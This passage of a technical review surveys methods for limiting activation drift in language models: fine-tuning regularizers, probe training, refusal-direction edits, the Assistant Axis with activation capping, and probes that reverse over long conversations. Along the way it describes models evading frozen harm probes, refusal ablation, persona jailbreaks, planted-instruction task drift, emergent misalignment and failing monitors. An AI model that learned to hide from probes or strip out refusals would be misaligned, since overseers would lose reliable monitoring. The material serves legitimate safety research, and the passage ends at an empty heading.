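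It is also difficult to choose which direction to hold. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that when the refusal direction was updated during fine-tuning, it became very unstable and often stopped controlling refusal, so the researchers calculated it once in advance. A single fixed direction may also miss part of how a model refuses. *RefusalGuard* (2026) therefore protects a subspace of several refusal directions. It freezes the original weights and trains small modules to edit the activations, while discouraging edits inside that subspace.

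### Concept ablation during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues proposed *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025. It does the opposite of preventative steering, by removing an unwanted concept from the activations during training instead of adding it. Suppose that the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept's subspace. The method replaces each activation with

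$$h'=(I-VV^\top)h$$

Later layers then receive no information along those directions, so the model can't use the concept to fit the training data. The same projection applies to the gradient on its way back through the network:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h}=(I-VV^\top)\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h'}$$

The gradient passed back through $h'$ therefore has no component along the concept direction $V$. For example, if $V$ is $(1,0)$ and the gradient at $h'$ is $(4,3)$, the layers below receive $(0,3)$.

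Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared this method with several others in *Inoculation Adapters*, using nine experiments across five model families. They argue that many tests of such methods are too easy, because a method can look good by preventing the model from learning anything, or from applying what it learns to new situations. Their training data therefore combined a wanted habit with an unwanted one, both of which could spread beyond the training task. In one experiment, they trained a model on harmful advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was meant to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment.

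On average, CAFT and KL regularization both gave a worse trade-off than preventative steering. KL regularization penalises changes in the model's next-token probabilities on neutral text. Confidence intervals were wide and the results varied a lot between experiments, so the ranking is uncertain.

Riché and colleagues' own method, the inoculation adapter, works on the same principle as preventative steering. They train a LoRA module to show the unwanted trait, freeze that module, and attach it while a second module learns the task, then discard the first. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering but kept less of the wanted behavior. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, which matches what Grant and colleagues found with random vectors.

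### Corridor regularization

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces corridor regularization, which allows small changes in a projection, whereas ProCon penalises any change. The method was developed for *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. For example, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls.

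Liu and colleagues scored each list by how much more likely the teacher's hidden instructions made it. At the start of training, this score barely predicted how far one training step on that list would move the student towards the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. But when they grouped lists by score and trained for 200 steps on each group, the correlations between a group's average score and the resulting drift were 0.77 to 0.85. Each example had a slight effect, but the effects accumulated, so it made sense to limit the total drift rather than filter the data.

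Let $\delta$ be the drift since the start of training, and let the permitted range run from $\tau_{\text{low}}$ to $\tau_{\text{high}}$. Inside this range the penalty $R$ should have no effect, so its derivative there should be zero. Beyond the upper edge, it should push back in proportion to the excess:

$$\frac{dR}{d\delta}=2\lambda(\delta-\tau_{\text{high}})$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength. Integrating from the edge, where the penalty is zero, gives $\lambda(\delta-\tau_{\text{high}})^2$. The same argument applies below the lower edge, so the full training loss is

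$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\left[\max(0,\delta-\tau_{\text{high}})^2+\max(0,\tau_{\text{low}}-\delta)^2\right]$$

Because the pushback starts from zero at the edge, the limit is soft. If the training data push $\delta$ upwards with a constant force $g$, the two forces balance where $2\lambda(\delta-\tau_{\text{high}})=g$, or

$$\delta=\tau_{\text{high}}+\frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

With an upper edge of 0.5, a force of 2 and $\lambda=10$, drift settles at 0.6. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the excess, to 0.05.

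Liu and colleagues measure $\delta$ from the log-probabilities that the model gives to a fixed set of answers, not from its raw activations. They first compare these log-probabilities with and without the trait-inducing instructions, which shows how the trait changes them. From this comparison they calculate a fixed set of weights $w$. During training, the drift is

$$\delta=w^\top(\ell_{\text{now}}-\ell_{\text{start}})$$

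where $\ell$ is the list of log-probabilities. They set the width of the corridor from how much the readings vary between questions in the original model, and check the drift every five training steps. Corridor regularization therefore controls internal representations only indirectly. If activations move without changing the likelihood of these answers, the measured drift is zero.

After training on number lists from a malicious teacher, Qwen 2.5 7B gave malicious responses 29.55% of the time. The corridor cut this to 6.45% with no loss of accuracy on the number task, while KL regularization could match that rate only by lowering accuracy by about 12 points. The corridor also cut the student's preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the original model's 1.1%.

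The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is weaker. With the corridor, the owl preference fell from 17.8% to 0.6%, but accuracy on the number task also fell by about four points. Llama hardly picked up the other traits even without the corridor, so there was little behaviour to prevent.

Even in Qwen, 6.45% of responses were malicious with the corridor in place, compared with none from the original model, although the average measured drift towards malice was zero. Some of the change must therefore have happened outside the measured coordinate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might cause a model to drift in this way despite the constraint.

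### BLOCK-EM and longer training

Longer training did defeat a similar constraint in Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had developed emergent misalignment from bad financial advice, and used steering tests to select 20 sparse autoencoder latents that controlled the misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those latents. For a latent whose activation had risen, the penalty is

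$$\max(0,\;z_{\text{now}}-z_{\text{original}})^2$$

so it has an effect only when the latent rises above its level in the original model. Latents that had fallen get the reverse penalty.

When the training data was bad financial advice, the strongest penalty cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers above the penalised one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence. Penalising the same 20 latents also worked for training data on other subjects. Across six of them, a moderate penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and success at the training task by 4%. That task was to give bad advice, so the model still gave bad advice on the subject it was trained on but was misaligned much less often on unrelated questions. Penalising random latents did not reduce misalignment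 in this way.

These results came from a single pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

- **The latents had changed meaning.** They think this is unlikely, because the autoencoder could still rebuild the activations accurately. That is only weak evidence, since later layers might use the same latents differently.
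- **Later layers had learned to get around the penalty.** Misalignment returned even with those layers frozen, so they were not necessary for it.
- **The model had found other directions at or below the penalised layer.** Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's, as the model wrote each token, eliminated the misalignment. A new search of the layer also found further latents that could control it.

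The third explanation fits best, because misalignment stayed lower when Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the longer training with the newly found latents added to the penalty. But 20 latents cover only a small part of an activation space with thousands of dimensions, and as long as the data reward bad advice, training can lower the loss by using directions that the penalty misses.

### Training against probes that keep up

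Instead of penalising a fixed set of directions, developers could update the target as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this idea with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. At each step, the model writes answers, a probe scores their activations, and the loss penalises any token whose score $z$ is not clearly on the safe side:

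$$\max(0,\;1+z)$$

A positive $z$ means the probe detects harm, and the penalty disappears only once $z$ is −1 or lower. A KL penalty on ordinary instructions helps preserve the model's other abilities.

When the probe was frozen, the model soon moved its activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary and went on giving harmful answers. When the researchers instead updated the probe after every training step, using the current model's activations on the same labelled examples, harmful answers became much less common, and in a separate experiment Qwen3 14B became more honest under pressure. Scores on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions did not drop much in either experiment.

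However, the training did not restore the original chat model's behaviour. One test model was a version of Llama 3 8B that researchers had modified to stop it refusing requests. After the training, it still rarely refused and often reinterpreted harmful requests as harmless. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, it gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". This answer is safe, but a developer using the original Llama as the reference state would still count it as drift.

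The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that developers should never train on signals from interpretability tools, because a model may learn to evade the tools they need for oversight. The result with frozen probes supports this concern. However, the researchers also found that a new linear probe fitted after training could detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as one fitted to the original model. This test used labelled examples of known kinds of misbehaviour, so it can't rule out that the model learned to hide something the labels don't cover. The approach also requires developers to refit their probes and maintain good labels for as long as training continues.

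### Steering built into the weights

Developers can also write a correction into the weights and release the edited model, but they can't control what users do with it next. In August 2026, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits survive ordinary fine-tuning. For a unit direction $d$ and a matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

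$$W'=W-a\,dd^\top W$$

With $a=1$, the matrix can no longer write along $d$. This has the same effect as ablating $d$ from the matrix's output every time the model runs.

Glass and colleagues removed or weakened the refusal direction in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned all the weights. After supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, the refusal rate rose to 61% and the edit had lost 69% of its effect, even though only about 0.1% of the dataset was refusals. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rate was only 7%, and the edit had lost 2% of its effect. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods. Glass and colleagues think the supervised data counteracted the edit more directly because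 it included examples of refusals.

A second edit, which made answers shorter, supports that view. The average length of answers to a request for a brief summary fell from 108 tokens to 61, then rose to only 69 after supervised fine-tuning on data that contained little to counteract the change. Results varied a lot between models, however, and in SOLAR 10.7B supervised fine-tuning completely undid both edits.

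The weights did not return to their old values when the behaviour came back, although Glass and colleagues had expected that they might. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, and the amount of recovery in the weights did not correlate significantly with the recovery in behaviour. Training can restore the behaviour through other weights. For example, if $d$ is the first coordinate, the edit sets the first row of $W$ to zero. Training can leave that row almost zero and write a refusal signal into the second row instead, if later layers can use it there.

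The study did not identify the new route. It also did not test whether ablating the same direction again would stop refusals, so the old direction may still play a part. Fine-tuning changed the weights along that direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but mostly in a different pattern from the one the edit had removed.

In this experiment the recovery made the models safer, because the edit had made them more willing to obey harmful requests. An edit meant to make a model safer could fail in the same way, and developers who checked the weights would find it almost intact. Glass and colleagues therefore recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. Developers who can steer a model while it runs can also extract a new vector from the updated model.

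## January 2026: drift away from the assistant character during a conversation

A model's activations can also drift while its weights stay fixed, because each new message changes the text the model processes. Retraining can't easily prevent this, since the same model may behave normally in one conversation and strangely in the next. In January 2026, researchers identified a direction in a chat model's activations that tracks how far the model has drifted from its usual assistant character, and tested a way to limit this drift as the model writes.

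### Task drift

Earlier work on drift within a conversation was about security. An AI system that summarises emails or search results reads text written by strangers, and if that text contains an instruction, the model may follow it instead of the user's request. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, called this departure from the user's request *task drift*. They recorded the activation at the last token twice, once after the model had read only the user's request and again after it had also read the outside text, and took the difference:

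$$\delta=h_{\text{request + text}}-h_{\text{request}}$$

The reference state is therefore the same model a moment earlier, so the detector doesn't need a list of the tasks users might set. A linear probe trained on these differences distinguished clean text from text with a planted instruction, with an AUC above 0.99 in six language models. The test data included jailbreaks and malicious instructions that were absent from the training data. But the labels recorded only whether the text contained a planted instruction, so a high score doesn't show that the model obeyed it.

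### The Assistant Axis

*Persona drift* is a model's move away from its intended character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. That experiment studied characters assigned in a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies drift from the default character, the helpful assistant that a chat model plays unless asked to play another.

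They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and built a map of possible characters for each model:

1. Choose 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and write five system prompts for each. Write 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, for example about people who take credit for others' work.
2. Have the model answer every question under every prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role.
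3. Have another model judge whether each answer plays the role fully, partly or not at all, and discard the failures.
4. Average the residual stream activations over all the tokens in the remaining answers. The result is a *role vector*. Full and partial performances of a role get separate vectors.
5. Collect another 1,200 answers to the same questions with neutral system prompts or none, and average their activations to represent the default assistant.

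The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the default assistant's mean activation and the mean of the $K$ fully played role vectors:

$$a=\mu_{\text{default}}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k$$

This vector is a difference of means, like most steering vectors. A high projection onto it means the model's activations resemble those of its default character.

The idea for this axis came from the role vectors. In all three models, they varied most along a direction with roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and characters such as bard and ghost at the other. The default assistant was almost at the evaluator end. It was not as close to either end of any of the next nine directions of variation.

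Steering tests support this interpretation. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models adopted other identities more readily. For example, when prompted to be an economist, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing activations towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks, in which a user tells the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request.

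The axis also seems to exist before chat training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from chat models and used it to steer the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When steered towards the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and mentioned religious purposes less often.

The directions found from the role vectors together explained only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat answers, so a single axis leaves out most of what activations contain. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and wording of the answers, and acknowledge that the assistant character may not be fully linear.

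### Conversations that cause persona drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had another AI model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The chat models mostly stayed near the assistant range in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the simulated users asked for particular creative voices.

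Lu and colleagues then tested whether the user's latest message could predict the model's position on the axis. They fitted a linear regression to embeddings of 15,000 messages. The embeddings explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position on the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away.

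They concluded that position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the previous position. The regression is stronger evidence that the latest message matters than that the previous position matters less. Suppose that, apart from random noise, every message in a coding conversation puts the model at 8 and every message in a philosophical one puts it at 3. The latest message would predict position well because it reveals the subject, but it could not predict the change between turns, which would be only noise. A direct test would compare how well the latest message and the previous position each predict the current position. Users also respond to what a model writes, so an early shift in the model could lead to messages that shift it further.

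Persona drift can reverse without any editing. In one conversation, the user used a jailbreak to make Qwen play a broker of insider information, and its projection dropped. When the user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how to research investments, the projection gradually returned to the assistant range. Qwen had complied with the earlier unethical requests, but after this return it refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated runs.

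The result for coding may not extend to every kind of question. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 long sessions with AI agents, most of them real software work. The researchers copied each session at several points and asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language?" A judge model scored how assistant-like the answer was, from 0 to 3. In a test of 23 models on one session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after filler text of the same length. These models were more likely to name a favourite language instead of saying they had no preference.

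This drift appeared early in a session and did not grow, so it doesn't look like gradual deterioration. Its average size is uncertain because the five judge models that scored answers across the whole collection disagreed even on whether the average change was positive or negative. The drift was clearer in Qwen 3 32B, one of the models in Lu and colleagues' study. It appeared in all 57 of Qwen's sessions, with an average drop of 0.47 points. But the transcripts came from other models, so Qwen may have partly imitated their style. In tests of newer models in September 2026, the drop was 1.20 points for Anthropic's Opus 5 and almost zero for OpenAI's GPT-6.

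The two studies are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured activations while models answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after coding work. Naming a favourite language is also harmless in itself.

### Distance as a sign of risk

To test whether distance from the assistant leads to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten innocuous questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed each exchange with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The model's position during the opening exchange had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of harmful answers that followed. Position therefore accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variation in that share (the square of the correlation).

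The correlation is only moderate because distance from the assistant doesn't show which character the model has moved towards. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Activations near the assistant end very rarely led to harm. A low projection is therefore a reason to look more closely at a conversation, but treating every low projection as harmful would cause false alarms when the model moves towards a character like the angel.

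The test used roles imposed by a prompt, so the correlation might differ when a model drifts gradually in conversation. The axis might also lose its meaning over a long conversation, as the factuality direction in Gemma 3 did.

### Activation capping

Anthropic explains that constantly steering a model towards the assistant character risks harming its abilities. *Activation capping* instead edits an activation only when its projection leaves the normal range, which here means falling below a minimum, $\tau$.

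Let $v$ be the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1. Adding $c\,v$ to an activation $h$ raises its projection by exactly $c$:

$$\langle h+c\,v,\;v\rangle=\langle h,v\rangle+c$$

If the projection is already at or above the floor, $c$ should be zero. Otherwise it should make up the shortfall, $\tau-\langle h,v\rangle$. Both cases fit in one expression:

$$c=\max(\tau-\langle h,v\rangle,\,0)=-\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

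Adding $c\,v$ to $h$ gives the rule that Lu and colleagues use:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Suppose the floor is 6 and an activation's projection is 5. Then $\min(5-6,0)=-1$, so the rule adds one unit of $v$ and the projection becomes 6. An activation with a projection of 7 gives $\min(7-6,0)=0$ and is unchanged. The rule makes the smallest edit that reaches the floor, because any movement perpendicular to $v$ would lengthen the edit without raising the projection. Since it only moves activations along $v$, it can't undo drift in other directions.

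### Choosing the floor and the layers

Lu and colleagues set the floor using projections from 912,000 answers, including default answers and role-play. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving abilities.

They also report that the default assistant's average projection lies near the 25th percentile. This is surprising because the default assistant is close to the high end of the axis, so most role-play should fall below it. They may have counted percentiles down from the assistant end. If the floor lies at the default average, roughly half of ordinary answers would normally fall below it, so capping may intervene more often than Anthropic suggests by calling it "light-touch".

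Capping was only useful when it covered several neighbouring layers, perhaps because later layers can undo an edit, as with refusal. It worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

### Results of capping

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks and report that it cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. Anthropic's summary of the same research gives the cut as "roughly 50%". The rates in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news article about the study, are closer to Anthropic's figure, with harmful answers falling from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama. The capped rates are still far higher than those without a jailbreak, when the models in the study gave harmful answers to the same questions at most 4.5% of the time.

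Four tests measured whether capping damaged the models' abilities:

| Test | Ability | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Overall performance did not fall at the chosen settings, and some scores rose slightly. Qwen's mathematics score rose from 81% to 83%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

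However, Lu and colleagues used these same jailbreaks and ability tests to choose the settings. They tried many combinations of floor, depth and number of layers, and looked for the best trade-off. The combination they chose probably benefited from some luck, so it is likely to do somewhat worse on new tests. They also compared settings by adding up the changes across the four ability tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. A stronger evaluation would fix the settings first and then measure them on new jailbreaks and ability tests.

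Lu and colleagues also replayed several troubling conversations with capping switched on. In one, a user came to believe they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. The original Qwen's reply included "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model's reply hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama's original reply endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model's reply identified signs of serious emotional distress. The replays reused the users' original messages, which were written in response to the uncapped models, so a real user might have responded differently to the capped ones.

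Restoring the projection does not always restore behaviour. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end after a coding session by adding a vector at layer 32. The projection recovered as they increased the strength, but the assistant-like score for the answers fell by 0.24 points. They tried only four strengths, including zero, and edited one layer, so the result doesn't show that capping several layers would also fail. It does show that a monitor measuring the same axis could indicate a successful correction when the answers had not improved.

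A short reminder that the model was an AI assistant worked much better and brought scores close to the maximum in nearly all the models tested. The reminder included the statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, so it partly dictated the answers to the test questions.

### What a floor might suppress

A floor limits every move away from the assistant character, including moves a user has good reason to want. A novelist may need a villain's voice, and a language student may want to practise with a rude shopkeeper. The floor would push back an angel character as well as a demon, since the two are about equally far from the assistant.

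Lu and colleagues found that Qwen could still take on the insider-trading role with capping switched on, but it redirected the user to ethical alternatives or refused. This is a good result when a user wants help with insider trading, but in fiction the same behavior could stop the model from playing a villain convincingly. None of the four ability tests measures fiction or sustained role-play, so the finding that capping preserved the model's abilities doesn't cover these uses.

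Emotional conversations raise a harder problem because they caused some of the strongest drift and worst answers. The capped models still offered support and encouraged users to seek help from other people. But a grieving person may want a warmer answer than the default assistant usually gives, and warmth could lower the projection without being dangerous. EQ-Bench tests emotional intelligence, but a good score doesn't show that distressed people would find the capped model helpful. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped answers were the best possible.

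An assistant-like manner doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. With constant steering towards the assistant, Gemma responded to a jailbreak about self-harm as protest by recommending sources of help, but also wrote that "sometimes more drastic measures are necessary". A developer would therefore need to check the content of corrected answers as well as their tone.

### Steering to a target projection

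In April 2026, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested two other ways to edit only the activations that seem to need it, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They trained a linear probe to distinguish honest from dishonest answers and steered along its direction, $\hat v$. The probe's decision boundary, $m$, determines which activations to edit. Let $\rho$ be an activation's projection onto $\hat v$.

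*Steer-to-Target-Projection* moves any activation below the boundary to a fixed target, $s$:

$$h'=h+(s-\rho)\,\hat v\qquad\text{if }\rho<m$$

*Steer-to-Mirror-Projection* pushes an activation across the boundary in proportion to how far below it the activation started:

$$h'=h+2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v\qquad\text{if }\rho<m$$

With $\alpha=1$, the activation ends up as far above the boundary as it was below. Uniform steering, the comparison method, adds the same vector to every activation. The table shows how each method would change three projections if the floor and boundary were 6, the target were 9 and uniform steering added 4:

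| Starting projection | Capping | Target | Mirror, $\alpha=1$ | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 5.9 | 6 | 9 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Steering to a target treats activations just either side of the boundary very differently. An activation at 5.9 moves to 9, while one at 6.1 does not change. Capping and mirroring make only small changes near the boundary.

Herbster and colleagues used much stronger settings than those in the table. For honesty in Llama 3.3 70B, the mirror method worked best with $\alpha=4$, which would move a projection of 5 to 13. The target was 36 standard deviations above the mean for honest answers. They calculated that standard deviation from averages over whole answers, which vary less than individual tokens. Even so, the target was well beyond the typical honest answer, whereas capping moves a projection no further than the floor.

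They used system prompts that told Llama to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to undo the effect by steering. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100:

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious prompt, uniform steering | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
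| Malicious prompt, target projection | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious prompt, mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

All three methods recovered much of the lost behaviour, and uniform steering did about as well as the target method. These scores come from edits to every token, including the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues edited only the tokens the model wrote, honesty rose only to between 38 and 42, so much of the benefit came from changing how the model processed the malicious instruction in the prompt. Gradual persona drift involves no such instruction, and these results may not carry over to it.

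The selective methods had a clearer advantage on general ability. Uniform steering lowered scores on all three ability tests, while the mirror method preserved them best. The target method preserved them in most cases but reduced them when it steered Llama towards honesty. In that case, activations on ordinary questions often fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method corrected text unrelated to lying. A floor on the Assistant Axis could cause the same problem if normal activations often fell below it.

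Herbster and colleagues also steered two AI players towards honesty in a version of the game Among Us, where players called impostors must deceive the others. The impostors' share of wins fell from 51% to 5% with the target method and to 20% with the mirror method. This supports their claim that honesty steering works in new settings, but it also shows that selective steering can suppress lying even where the rules allow it.

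Steering along the honesty direction also worked on a Llama model that had become misaligned after training on risky financial data. The misaligned model scored 46.2% on MASK, an honesty benchmark, compared with 56.3% for the original. Steering raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. Both are well above the original's score, so steering did not return the model to its reference state, though the added honesty may be welcome. Herbster and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction. Successful steering is weak evidence for that, since persona vectors from early in pretraining can still steer a finished model even though their directions have since changed a lot.

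### Repetition over many turns

A correction that works on one answer may cause problems later, because the model reads its own edited answers as the conversation continues. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 conversations of five turns for honesty and 40 conversations of ten turns for compassion. They counted how often the model reused sentences with nearly the same meaning, and how often it repeated four-word sequences from earlier turns. The researchers also tracked unsteered models, because both measures tend to rise in any long conversation.

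All three methods kept the desired trait throughout, but uniform steering caused the most repetition, followed by the target method and then the mirror method. In the honesty conversations, repetition under the mirror method was close to that of the honest model without steering. Under uniform steering, the compassion conversations also became less coherent over the ten turns. Scoring only the first answer, or only honesty and compassion, would have missed these differences.

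*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar problem over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, which was meant to keep expressing a chosen concept in fluent text. With contrastive activation addition, a form of uniform steering, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetitive loops. The share fell from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method, which steers within a subspace of several directions, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt asking for the concept.

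That experiment used only five concepts and tested how well steering could add a concept rather than correct drift. In the same experiment, SEA, an existing method that edits projections, made the model express the concept in at most 2% of replies. Selective or projection-based editing can reduce repetition, but developers still need to test each method over conversations as long as they expect users to have.

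## 2026: directions whose meaning and effect change with context

Activation capping and steering to a target both measure an activation against a direction that researchers found earlier, usually on short prompts. If the direction changes meaning during a conversation, the activation's projection onto it will be misleading, and an edit along it may push the model the wrong way. In January 2026, Lampinen and colleagues showed that directions for factuality and ethics can reverse within a few turns. Several newer steering methods adapt to the input, but most adjust how strongly they push along a direction and assume the direction still means the same thing.

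### Balanced questions and the margin score

A probe for factuality can succeed just by detecting the word "yes" if most factual answers in its training data are "yes". To prevent this, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, then checked the questions by hand. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once with each answer, and recorded its activation as it processed the "Yes" or "No". They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to distinguish factual from non-factual answers.

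The regression gives each answer a score $\phi$, which is positive if it classifies the answer as factual. If question $q_i$ has a factual answer $a_i^+$ and a non-factual answer $a_i^-$, the *margin score* is

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

Suppose that before a conversation, the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual answer scores −3. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\phi})$ converts these scores into probabilities of being factual, 88% and 5%. The question adds $2-(-3)=5$ to the margin. After the conversation, the factual answer scores −1 and the non-factual answer scores 2, so the probabilities are 27% and 88%. The question now adds $-1-2=-3$ to the margin, and the classifier rates the non-factual answer as more likely to be factual.

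A positive margin doesn't guarantee correct classifications, though. If both original scores fell by 4, to −2 and −7, the difference would still be 5, but the classifier would call both answers non-factual. In one experiment, all the scores similarly moved somewhat towards non-factual, but the order of the two kinds of answer also reversed.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and should give the opposite of the real answer. They then added two example questions with false answers, one of which was that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica. Before the prompt, the direction cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers. The separation weakened after the instruction and reversed after the examples. A direction for ethics also reversed, and both results held in Qwen3 14B.

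The model's own answers changed too, and its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 11.8%. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model treated as appropriate. Chat training rewards factual answers, so the appropriate answer is normally the factual one, but on opposite day it is the false one.

To correct for this, they added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the probe's training data and kept the labels tied to the real facts. The new probe needed a direction that worked both with and without the instruction. They used this probe for the longer conversations.

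### The consciousness and chakras conversations

One conversation, from earlier published research, was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The second is the clearer test, because there is less dispute about the right answers. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
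|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Similarly, the margins stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's own subject. The robust probe did little better than the original one, so training it to withstand opposite day did little to help in these conversations. The reversal appeared in every layer where the probe could reliably detect factuality, starting about a third of the way through the model.

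A developer can't repair such a monitor by flipping the sign of its direction, because that would make it wrong about the general questions. Testing the monitor with general science questions during a conversation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the monitor would pass the test.

Contrast-Consistent Search, which uses no labels, was even less reliable. It looks for a direction that gives consistent readings on yes/no questions. The directions it found often did worse than chance after a long conversation, even on general facts.

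The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed, perhaps because it was worse at using the conversation.

### Live conversations, arguments and stories

Gemma had not written its side of these replayed conversations, so the researchers repeated the consciousness conversation live, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as possible. They saw a similar reversal, so the model's representations can change whether or not it wrote the earlier replies.

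They also replayed an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The factuality readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. In the chakras conversation, they added an exchange in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. This moved the readings for chakras questions substantially back towards the correct answers, but the margin did not become positive. The margin for general questions unexpectedly shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

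Stories had a much weaker effect when the conversation presented them as fiction. After the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings barely moved. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious moved them more, but still much less than the conversations did. Strange claims alone therefore don't explain the reversals, and it seems to matter whether the model made the claims in its own voice.

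### Steering that reverses

Lampinen and colleagues tested steering with a separate direction, taken from the token just before the answer. Without a preceding conversation, steering along it made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely.

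A developer who tested the vector only on the consciousness conversation would have concluded that it was safe in long conversations. The steering experiment used a different direction at a different token, so it doesn't show that the factuality direction itself controls answers. The study also covered too few conversations to show how common reversals are in ordinary use.

### Did the model's beliefs change?

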